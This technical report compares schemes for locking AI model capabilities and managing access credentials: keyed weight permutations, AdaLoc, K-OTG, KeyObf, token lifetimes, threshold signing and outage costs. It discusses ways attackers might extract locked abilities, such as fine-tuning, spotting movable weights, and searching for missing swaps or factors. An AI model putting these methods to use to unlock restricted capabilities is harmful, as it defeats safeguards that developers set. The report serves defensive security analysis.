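Training both arrangements at every step roughly doubles the compute needed for pretraining. Training the keyed arrangement only once every 20 steps cut the extra compute to about 5 per cent, with little loss of quality. The public model also needed about 6 per cent more steps to perform as well as an ordinary model, so matching the ordinary model would take about 11 per cent more compute in total.

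The key is so small that limits on outgoing data would do little to stop its theft. In theory, it could fit in about 6 kilobytes for the 180-million-parameter model, 13 kilobytes for the larger one and 270 kilobytes for a model with 100 billion parameters. The researchers' own key files are larger because they list every swap as text.

A simpler alternative would be to publish an ordinary model and give approved users an adapter containing the restricted abilities. For the smaller model, an adapter that performed about as well in Spanish was 3 megabytes, more than 500 times the minimum size of the key. El Feghali and colleagues prefer a key because it is easier to distribute and lets outside researchers study all the weights. But outsiders can't extract an ability from an adapter they don't have. A Tiered Language Model lacks this protection because everyone gets the weights that contain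 the ability.

### Attacks without the key

The researchers tested two ways that someone with the published weights but no key might extract the 400 biographies. In the first, the attacker fine-tuned the public model on half of the biographies. The model learned those 200 but recalled none of the other 200, even after 100 passes through the data. Models not previously trained on any of the biographies gave the same result.

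El Feghali and colleagues contrast this with password-locked models, which fine-tuning easily unlocked. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Greenblatt and colleagues hid general skills in those models. An example of good programming helps a model write other programs, but learning one invented person's salary doesn't help it predict another's. A closer test would be to fine-tune the public model on a little Spanish and check whether it learned faster than an ordinary model. All the attacks in El Feghali and colleagues' study targeted the biographies, so this remains untested.

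The second attack looked for the movable parts, which tended to have smaller weights than the rest after private fine-tuning. An attacker who knew how many there were and picked the parts with the smallest weights was correct about 54 per cent of the time. This didn't reveal which parts swapped places, but it could narrow a search.

### What someone can do with most of the key

A third attack simulated a partial leak of the key. The researchers applied random subsets of the swaps to the smaller model, from 5 per cent of the key up to all of it, and averaged the results over 100 subsets for each fraction. To test recall, they gave the model three facts about an invented person and asked for the fourth. Accuracy stayed near zero until the attacker had more than 90 per cent of the key, then rose steeply.

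An organisation might conclude that it can safely split the key. If ten laboratories each held a tenth of the swaps, any nine of them would together have 90 per cent of the key and apparently couldn't use it.

That conclusion would be wrong, because a real attacker would look for the missing swaps, while the attacker in the test applied only the known ones. One key for the smaller model, which the researchers used to time the swapping, contained 880 swaps, so someone with 90 per cent of it would lack only 88. The key in the biography test may have had more.

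Those 88 swaps involve 176 parts. Even if the attacker knew which parts they were, the number of ways to pair them up has about 160 digits, far too many to try. But there are only 15,400 possible pairs, and the attacker could test them one at a time if each correct swap slightly improved the model's answers. The steep rise above 90 per cent suggests that extra swaps help once the attacker has most of the key. Nobody has shown that this search would work for an attacker who starts with 90 per cent of the key. El Feghali and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested searches for the permutation and offer no cryptographic proof that the key is secure.

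Splitting the key file with Shamir's scheme avoids this problem. If rebuilding the key required shares from seven of the ten laboratories, any six together would still have no part of it. This guarantee covers only what the shares reveal, so someone could still attack the published weights directly.

Anyone who assembles the key and applies it can save the unlocked weights. Comparing them with the public weights would reveal every swap, so leaking the unlocked model also leaks the key.

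### Why a leaked capability key keeps working

Unlike a leaked API key, a leaked capability key can keep working indefinitely. Someone who has the key and a copy of the weights it unlocks can use it years later on a computer with no internet connection. The developer can remove the official download but can't recall the copies people have already made.

An expiry date wouldn't solve this. The official software could refuse to apply the key after a certain day, but it runs on the user's computer, where the user can set back the clock or remove the check. Since the key is just a list of swaps, the user could also write a short program to apply it.

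Replacing the key protects only later releases. Suppose a developer publishes a model in January, the key leaks in March, and a new version with a different key comes out in June. The old key won't unlock the June version, but anyone who has it can still use the restricted abilities of the January version. The harm depends on how quickly those abilities become outdated. A model's knowledge of flaws in current software may lose much of its value within a year, but its knowledge of how to make a pathogen may stay useful for longer.

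Creating a new key also requires pretraining a Tiered Language Model again, because it works properly only with the swaps used in its pretraining. Pretraining the 650-million-parameter model took about three and a half days on eight high-end processors, and a leading model would need far more computing.

A developer could perhaps pretrain a model with spare keys, though the researchers didn't test replacing one key with another. Pretraining took about 16 hours with three keys, compared with 12 for a model of the same size with one. Reshuffling an old model's weights would be risky, because *On the Vulnerability of Parameter-Level Defenses to Model Merging* (2026) shows that attackers with the original weights can reverse a different permutation-based defence.

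The risk of a leak grows with the number of approved users, since everyone at the same level has the same key. If each of 100 users independently has a 1 per cent chance of leaking it each year, the chance of at least one leak is 63 per cent in the first year and 99 per cent within five years. A provider that gave 100 customers separate API keys might have as many leaks, but could disable each leaked key without affecting the other customers.

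### Updating a model without sending it again

*Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes AdaLoc, a lock for models that their owners update often. The owner sets the most influential 5 per cent of the weights, roughly those with the largest values, to zero and uses the original values as the key. To update the model, the owner retrains only those weights and sends approved users a new key.

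The whole model is useless without the key, so a developer can't use AdaLoc to release a working model with only a few abilities locked. The key is also much larger than a list of swaps. It would take up about 10 gigabytes for a model with 100 billion parameters stored at two bytes each.

Wang and colleagues took an image classifier first trained on handwritten digits and updated it with pictures in 100 categories. The updated model was right 88.9 per cent of the time with the key and 1 per cent without it, which is no better than guessing. With three earlier locks, an unauthorised user got 76 to 87 per cent accuracy after the same kind of update. An attacker who fine-tuned the AdaLoc model on up to a fifth of the relevant data reached only 6.1 per cent, and up to 28.3 per cent on easier tasks. The researchers tested only models that classify images or text, not models that write.

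Wang and colleagues also claim that changing the key after each update stops people from using leaked keys on later versions. They didn't test this, and their design offers only limited protection. An update changes only the key, not the locked file, so anyone with an old key can still unlock the old model, which lacks only the abilities the update added. Wang and colleagues leave key rotation, revocation and threshold sharing to future research.

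### Keeping the lock on a server

An owner who keeps the lock on a server can refuse a leaked key. *Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)* (Khan, 2025) describes such a system, with separate keys for general use, programming and mathematics. Just before the model chooses each word, the server's software can scramble the model's internal numbers so that only the right key gives a sensible answer. In normal operation, the server returns a fixed message to any request without a key and doesn't run the model.

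Khan tested the system on models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. The models gave useful answers in at least 91 per cent of cases with the right key and in at most 10 per cent with a wrong key. The tests used only about 20 examples for each task, and the system produced text about 40 per cent more slowly than an unlocked model.

Khan acknowledges that the lock fails if someone can bypass the scrambling software. A person who had downloaded the weights could run them without it, so K-OTG doesn't protect published models. Khan recommends replacing leaked keys but didn't test this. Training uses the keys, so a new key might require further training.

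### A separate credential for each user

If everyone with the same permissions has the same key, a leaked copy doesn't show who leaked it. *A Model Obfuscation and Controllable Authorization Scheme for Deep Learning* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes KeyObf, a system that gives each user a separate credential. KeyObf is designed for models that run on customers' own devices.

KeyObf multiplies some of a model's weights by secret numbers, which distorts the model's results unless a later step corrects them. For example, if the owner multiplies a layer's weights by 0.25, the later step must multiply by 4. The owner splits the 4 into two factors, such as 0.2 and 20, and puts the 0.2 in the model that everyone receives and the 20 in an encrypted file for each approved user. Each user has a different key to decrypt their file, so the owner can add users without changing the model.

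Each file contains its user's ID, so a user who passes on their file and key unchanged can be traced. But the decrypted factors are the same for everyone, so a user who copies them from the device's memory can share them anonymously. Song and colleagues assume that authorised users don't share their credentials. They leave revocation and time limits to future work, and a device that stayed offline wouldn't receive notice of a revocation.

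The owner could try to mark each user's copy by making its factors slightly different, although Song and colleagues neither propose nor test this idea. In the more sensitive of two versions that they tested, raising all the factors by about 3 per cent still left the model with at least 90 per cent of its normal accuracy. But users could compare their copies and average the factors to remove the marks.

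This tolerance also helps attackers, who don't need to find the exact factors. Song and colleagues simulated an attacker who tried different factors and measured the model's errors on 100 labelled images. With ten unknown factors, the search recovered a usable model within 2,000 attempts in all three trials. It succeeded once with 22 factors and never with 44 or more. Someone with the model on their own computer could make far more than 2,000 attempts, so the failures don't prove that the larger sets of factors are safe. The successes show that feedback from a model can guide a search, and someone with most of a Tiered Language Model's key might use feedback in the same way.

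The table compares the four schemes. Of the measures it lists, the researchers tested only AdaLoc's updates in an experiment.

| Scheme | Updating the model or its users | Revoking a leaked key | Tracing a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiered Language Models, by El Feghali and colleagues | A new key requires new pretraining | Impossible for versions already published | No, because everyone at the same level has the same key |
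| AdaLoc, by Wang and colleagues | The owner sends only a new key | An old key still restores the old version | No, because everyone has the same key |
| K-OTG, by Khan | A new key might require further training | Possible on the server | Only to a role, such as programming |
| KeyObf, by Song and colleagues | The owner can add users without changing the model | Left to future work | Only if the user shares their original file |

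## Costs in latency, availability and operation

Most of these measures add only milliseconds to the time a user waits for an AI model's answer. Their larger drawbacks are outages when software can't renew a credential, and the staff time spent tracking credentials and the systems that issue them.

### Latency

Getting a new token takes longer than checking one, but a program does it rarely. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) describes a broker that gives AI agents a new temporary credential for each change they make to a company's cloud systems. In 5,000 trials, AWS took a median of 46.7 milliseconds (ms) to issue a credential, and the slowest 1 per cent took more than 158 ms. One sentence in the paper gives 105.2 ms for this step, but its tables give 46.7 ms. The broker ran on AWS's own servers, so a program elsewhere would probably wait longer.

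Network delay can add more latency than computation. *OrionLink* (2026), a paper about a login system that protects users' privacy, reports that renewing a token took 2.6, 124, 273 and 521 ms in four settings. The computation took only 1.2 ms.

Suppose the retailer's chatbot receives 15-minute tokens, renews each one after 12 minutes and answers 40 questions a minute. Each token then covers 480 questions. Even the slowest of those renewals would add an average of only about 1.1 ms per question, and no shopper would wait for it if the server renewed the token in the background.

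A token can also expire after a set number of requests. *SAGA* (2025), a design for controlling how AI agents communicate, limits tokens by both time and number of requests. If each token allows Q requests, the time a program spends getting tokens for m requests is:

set-up time = (network round trip + cryptographic work) × m/Q, with m/Q rounded up

The cryptographic work took 7 ms per token. With a 100 ms round trip, 100 requests would need 10.7 seconds of set-up if each token allowed one request, but 1.1 seconds if each allowed ten. The larger quota also lets an intruder who takes over an agent make ten requests before needing another token. In three office tasks with a quota of ten, the system added 0.165 seconds, while the models took 27 to 364 seconds.

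Some safeguards add work to every request, so a program can't spread that work over many requests. DPoP, for example, requires a new signature each time. *AIP* (2026) proposes an identity system for AI agents that doesn't use DPoP but also creates and checks a signed token for each call. This added about 0.2 ms to a call between two programs on the same computer. In another test, one agent passed a task to a second, and the identity steps took 2.4 ms of the 2.75-second total. Two calls to Gemini 2.5 Flash, which took an average of 1.0 and 1.7 seconds, made up most of the total. The researchers ran this test only ten times, on one machine.

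A server that checks self-contained tokens can keep a copy of the issuer's public key, as *Federating Trust Perimeters* (2026) notes. In a case study of developer tools, *Enterprise Identity Integration for AI-Assisted Developer Services* (2026) reports that each check took about 5 ms with a stored key and 25 to 35 ms when the server had to fetch it.

Asking a separate service to approve each action adds delay. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) measured a median of 53 ms for an online service, not counting the network trip between the agent and the service. Running the check locally took 174 ms because the software started a new Python process each time.

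Threshold signing needs little computation but several messages. *Multilayer Environment and Toolchain for Holistic NetwOrk Design and Analysis* (2023) found that a FROST signature took about 0.5 ms without network delays, and up to 42 ms with 32 signers using isolated hardware. If each of FROST's two rounds of messages took 100 ms, the network would account for most of the delay. Methods designed to resist quantum computers are slower. *FIPS 204-Compatible Threshold ML-DSA via Shamir Nonce DKG* (2026) reports 4 to 60 ms with one protocol and 17 to 94 ms with another, as the threshold rises from 2 to 32.

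The table applies these figures to the retailer's chatbot. It assumes that the retailer's identity system signs a new identity token for each renewal.

| Step | Time per use | How often | Average per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting a credential from AWS | 46.7 ms | Every 480 questions | 0.1 ms |
| Slowest renewal in *OrionLink* | 521 ms | Every 480 questions | 1.1 ms |
| Threshold signature on the identity token | About 200 ms, with the assumed network delay | Every 480 questions | 0.4 ms |
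| Signing and checking a token, as in *AIP* | 0.2 ms | Every question | 0.2 ms |
| Checking a token with a stored public key | 5 ms | Every question | 5 ms |
| Online approval of each action | 53 ms plus the network trip | Every question | At least 53 ms |
| The model's answer, as in *AIP* | 1,000 to 1,700 ms | Every question | 1,000 to 1,700 ms |

Only the online approval would add as much as 5 per cent to a one-second answer.

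### How long software can survive an outage

If the issuing service fails, a program can keep working until its current credential expires. Suppose every program renews its credential after a fraction f of the lifetime T. A program that has just renewed when the service fails has the whole of T left, but one that was about to renew has only (1 − f)T. For N programs, with T in seconds for the second formula:

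outage that every program survives = (1 − f)T

renewals per second = N / (fT)

If the outage lasts for a time D, longer than (1 − f)T but shorter than T, some of the programs stop. With renewals spread evenly over time:

share of programs that stop = (D − (1 − f)T) / (fT)

The table shows the results for a company with 30,000 agents that renew their credentials after 80 per cent of the lifetime. The last two columns give the share of agents that have stopped by the end of the outage.

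| Lifetime | Outage that every agent survives | Renewals per second | Stopped by a 10-minute outage | Stopped by a six-hour outage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 3 minutes | 42 | 58% | 100% |
| One hour | 12 minutes | 10 | None | 100% |
| 12 hours | 2.4 hours | 0.9 | None | 38% |
| 24 hours | 4.8 hours | 0.4 | None | 6% |

Lengthening the credential lifetime from 15 minutes to an hour would keep all the agents working through a ten-minute outage. It would also quadruple the average loss from a copied credential if the thief started using it at once.

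Renewing credentials earlier is often a better way to survive outages than making them last longer. If the agents renewed their 15-minute credentials halfway through the lifetime, they could all survive an outage of 7.5 minutes. If they still renewed at 80 per cent of the lifetime, the company would need 37.5-minute credentials to achieve the same.

Early renewal helps a thief slightly, because the old credential keeps working until it expires. If a thief copies a credential at a random moment while the agent is using it, the average time left is T(1 − f/2), where T is the credential's lifetime and f is the fraction of that lifetime that passes before renewal. That is 9 minutes for a 15-minute credential renewed at 80 per cent, 11 minutes for one renewed halfway, and 22.5 minutes for the 37.5-minute credential renewed at 80 per cent. Renewing the 15-minute credential halfway also creates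 more traffic, with 67 renewals a second compared with 17 for the longer credential.

A longer token lifetime doesn't guarantee more time to renew if the software always waits until the last moment. Anthropic's client, for example, leaves only about 90 seconds between its first renewal attempt and an error, whether the token lasts an hour or a day. But with day-long tokens, fewer programs would need to renew during an outage. A ten-minute outage would stop about 15 per cent of programs with one-hour tokens but only 0.6 per cent with 24-hour tokens.

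The issuing service must also keep up with the renewals, which may be hard if several servers sign each identity token jointly. *Thetacrypt* (2025) tested threshold cryptography on cloud servers. Seven servers could produce about 64 FROST signatures a second before delays rose sharply, but only about 8 threshold RSA signatures. With 127 servers, the limit was about one signature a second for both schemes. Placing the servers on different continents increased the delay but barely changed the capacity.

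Seven such servers using FROST could therefore handle the 42 renewals a second that the company with 15-minute credentials needs. With RSA, they couldn't quite handle one-hour credentials. More powerful servers or a smaller signing group would probably help.

### When keys and identity services fail

These formulas assume that services keep accepting tokens the issuer has already produced, which they didn't do in Microsoft's 2021 outage. According to the company's preliminary explanation, given in *Authentication errors across multiple Microsoft services* (Turscak, 2021), an automated system regularly removed old signing keys. Because of a bug, it also removed a key that staff had marked to be kept for a complicated migration.

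At about 19:00 UTC on 15 March, a key disappeared from Microsoft's published list of valid keys. Applications that read the new list stopped trusting tokens signed with that key. A longer token lifetime wouldn't have helped, because applications could reject even a token issued a minute earlier.

Microsoft restored the list at 21:05, but some applications had stored the faulty version. Major services such as Teams recovered sooner, while some storage systems remained affected until 09:25 the next morning, more than 14 hours after the outage began. Microsoft had been building a backup authentication system, but it covered only issuing tokens, not checking them. According to Turscak, the company had already added protections against mistakes in adding a key, but those for removing one weren't ready.

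Another rotation failed at the internet company Cloudflare on 21 March 2025. Engineers installed new credentials for its R2 storage service in the wrong environment, believed they had updated the live one, and deleted the old credentials at 20:37 UTC. Nothing failed for an hour because the deletion took time to reach the storage systems, according to Cloudflare (2025). *Cloudflare Attributes Service Outage to Faulty Password Rotation* (GBHackers, 2025) reports that the outage then lasted an hour and seven minutes, during which every attempt to store data and about 35 per cent of attempts to read it failed. An hour without failures after deleting a key therefore doesn't prove that nothing needs it. Checking which key the live software was using would have been more reliable.

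An issuing service can fail even when its keys are correct. On 2 February 2026, a policy change at Microsoft disrupted Azure's virtual machines in several regions. After engineers had dealt with that fault, a surge of traffic overwhelmed the service behind managed identities in two US regions, and customers had trouble getting tokens from 00:10 to 06:05 UTC on 3 February, according to Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026). Singal (2026) reports that the two related failures lasted more than ten hours in total.

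A program in those regions that used its managed identity to get one-hour OpenAI tokens could have lost access to the model even though OpenAI was working normally. The failure also lasted longer than the 2.4 hours that every agent with a 12-hour credential could keep working through.

A fault in a company's secrets store can also spread to other systems. On 15 December 2025, the identity company SecureAuth had an outage of about 90 minutes after its secrets vault briefly lost its network connection. Programs that depended on the vault restarted repeatedly, and automatic scaling added to the restarts until they overloaded a database, according to SecureAuth's *Cloud Services Issue* (2025).

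Services also fail when nobody renews a certificate in time. Unity, which makes software for video games, had intermittent login errors for PlayStation users from 24 October to 4 November 2025 because its automation for expired certificates had failed (Unity's *[Authentication] Intermittent Authentication errors on Playstation Identity Provider* (2025)). ThousandEyes, a network-monitoring company, reported that an expired certificate and a failed attempt to update it affected about 600 customers of ServiceNow, a business-software company.

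Surveys suggest that such failures are common, though the companies that publish them sell solutions to the problem. In a July 2025 survey by DigiCert, cited by Encryption Consulting, 45 per cent of large companies reported downtime related to certificates in the previous year. A CyberArk report puts the figure at 72 per cent of organisations. Both figures show that many organisations struggle with credentials that expire far less often than AI tokens, though neither measures how often AI tokens fail.

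### Ways to survive outages, and what they give an attacker

**Randomised renewal times.** If 30,000 agents start together after a software update, they will all try to renew their 15-minute credentials 12 minutes later. In the tests for *Sovereign Execution Broker*, AWS began rejecting requests above about 240 a second. At that rate, issuing 30,000 credentials would take just over two of the three minutes left before the old credentials expired and agents began to stop.

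Each agent could instead renew its credential at a random point between 50 and 80 per cent of its lifetime. The requests would then arrive over four and a half minutes, at about 111 a second. Agents should also wait a random and increasingly long time between failed attempts, so they don't overwhelm the service when it recovers. A thief gains almost nothing from this except the slightly longer life of a credential that its owner replaced early.

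Servers can cache the information they need to check tokens, just as programs cache the tokens themselves. *HDP* (2026), a proposal for recording which person authorised an AI agent's task, contrasts token exchange, which needs a working server, with signed records that anyone can check offline. Offline checks still work during an outage, but they can miss a revocation.

The length of time that a server trusts its stored information affects both how quickly revocation takes effect and how long the server can keep accepting requests if the revocation service fails. The broker for AI agents refreshed its list of revocations every five seconds, and revoked credentials stopped working after 2.6 seconds on average and 5.2 at most. In a simulated outage of the revocation service, the broker rejected every request once the stored information was five seconds old.

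If the broker had trusted revocation information for an hour, agents could have kept working through a short outage, but a thief could also have kept using a credential its owner had just revoked. That would have given attackers a reason to disrupt the revocation service. A company could accept hour-old information for ordinary questions to a public model and require a fresh check for access to unreleased models or administrative functions.

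A company can also keep a permanent emergency key for when the issuing service fails, but it must store the key somewhere that doesn't depend on that service. In 2021, a Microsoft outage affected both Azure's administration portal and Key Vault, its service for storing secrets, so customers who kept an emergency key in Key Vault may not have been able to retrieve it.

An emergency key is an ordinary bearer credential that a thief could use for years. The company can reduce this risk by giving the key a low spending cap, keeping it disabled until an emergency, raising an alarm whenever someone uses it, and replacing it afterwards. Somebody must still be able to log in to the provider and enable the key while the company's identity system is down. The key should be inaccessible to AI agents and everyday software, which would otherwise use it whenever a credential renewal failed.

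### Work for developers and administrators

A company can't replace or revoke a key quickly without knowing who owns it and what uses it. Kenney and colleagues recommend recording each connection's owner, environment, provider, credential type, permissions, expiry date, replacement method and data sensitivity. Keeping this list accurate takes continual effort, since people change jobs and programs move.

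Naming an owner matters because developers may assume someone else is responsible for leaks. In the survey and interviews for *Pushed by Accident* (2022), some developers said they didn't feel responsible for leaked secrets because other teams, managers and clients had access too. The paper also found little thorough guidance on what to do after a leak.

**Long agent jobs.** An agent that works for six hours with 15-minute tokens needs about 30 of them. With only one token, the job will fail after 15 minutes. Giving the job its own identity, which can obtain new tokens until a fixed deadline, is safer than giving it a permanent key, though an intruder on the machine could still get new tokens until the deadline. The job should also save its progress so that one failed renewal doesn't waste hours of paid model use.

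A program whose clock is slow may renew its token too late. For example, if it renews a 15-minute token when its clock shows 12 minutes since issue, but the clock is five minutes slow, the token expired two minutes earlier. The clock must be slow by less than (1 − f)T, where T is the token's lifetime and f is the fraction of it that passes before renewal. In this example the limit is three minutes, which is also the longest outage of the token issuer that every program can survive. A program can avoid this problem by counting the seconds since it received the token instead of comparing the expiry time with its clock.

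Servers can tolerate clock errors by accepting tokens slightly after they expire, but five minutes of tolerance would add a third to the life of a stolen 15-minute token. DPoP also depends on accurate clocks because each signed message includes the time. A server that accepts older messages has to store their identifiers for longer to prevent reuse.

**Small teams.** A team of three may have nobody to run an identity system or a gateway. Of the 54 articles and forum posts that Basak and colleagues reviewed, 28 recommended a dedicated system for managing secrets, though the researchers note that this takes significant time and money. Fourteen recommended encrypting the secrets, which practitioners suggest for single developers and small teams. Encryption needs no extra servers, but the team must protect the encryption key and can't give people different levels of access.

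Even ready-made tools can be hard to learn. In *It Should Be Easy but* (2025), Neil, Mungara and colleagues observed 21 computer science master's students as they moved a password from a program's code into one of three popular tools. All but one had managed secrets at a company. They generally liked the tools' features but struggled when the instructions lacked relevant examples or described commands inconsistently. Many turned to other websites or tried workarounds, which often took more time. The sample was a small group of students at one university, so experienced engineers might do better.

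A small team can get much of the benefit with little work by setting a low spending cap, giving each program its own key and choosing an expiry date.

People who hold shares of a rarely used key may leave the company or forget where they put their shares. Suppose each of three holders has a 5 per cent chance of losing their share each year, and any two shares are enough to use the key. If nobody checks for three years, the chance that the key becomes unusable is about 5.5 per cent. If the company checks every year and replaces any missing share, the chance over three years falls to about 2.2 per cent. The company can check each share separately, so checking doesn't have to expose the key.

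One forgotten permanent key can undo most of the benefit of short lifetimes. Suppose a company has 100 programs that are equally likely to leak their credentials. It gives 99 of them 15-minute tokens, but a developer leaves a permanent key in the last as a workaround because its renewals kept failing. At METR's rate of loss, and if the company took three weeks to notice a theft, a leaked token would cost $150 on average and a leak of the permanent key would cost $600,000. The permanent key would account for nearly 98 per cent of the expected loss.

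Administrators should count both the programs that have switched to tokens and the permanent keys that still work. They should also fix unreliable renewals promptly, because developers who can't depend on the official method will find another.

### Comparing the measures

The table compares each measure's costs with the kind of leak it limits best.

| Measure | Added latency | Availability | Work | Leak it limits best |
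|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-lived tokens | Usually under half a second per renewal, often in the background | Programs stop if they can't renew in time | Setting up identities and rules, and keeping renewals reliable | A token that someone copies once |
| Scheduled rotation | None per request | A mistake can disable working software | Finding every copy of a key, or automating its replacement | A copied key that nobody has noticed |
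| Automatic revocation | None per request | Programs that use the key stop at once | Little beforehand, but urgent replacement afterwards | A key in public code |
| Gateway | An extra network trip and check | All callers depend on it | Running and protecting another server | A caller's credential, or a key that an agent might reveal |
| Narrow scopes and spending caps | Little or none | A limit that is too tight, or a thief who uses it up, can stop the software | Choosing limits and reviewing them as services change | Heavy spending, even by an intruder who stays |
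| Binding to a device | About 0.2 ms for similar signatures | Device failures and clock errors can block access | Support from both the provider and the caller's software | A token copied without its private key |
| Split key, rebuilt for each use | Minutes or longer if people must meet | Too many absent holders or lost shares make the key unusable | Choosing holders and checking their shares | Theft of fewer shares than the threshold |
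| Threshold signing | Under 1 ms of calculation for a small FROST group, plus two rounds of messages | Works while enough servers are available | Running several separately managed servers | Theft from fewer servers than the threshold |
| Capability key in published weights | None once the user has unlocked the model | Works offline | Special training, repeated for a new key | Use by people who never obtain the key; it does not limit a leak of the key itself |
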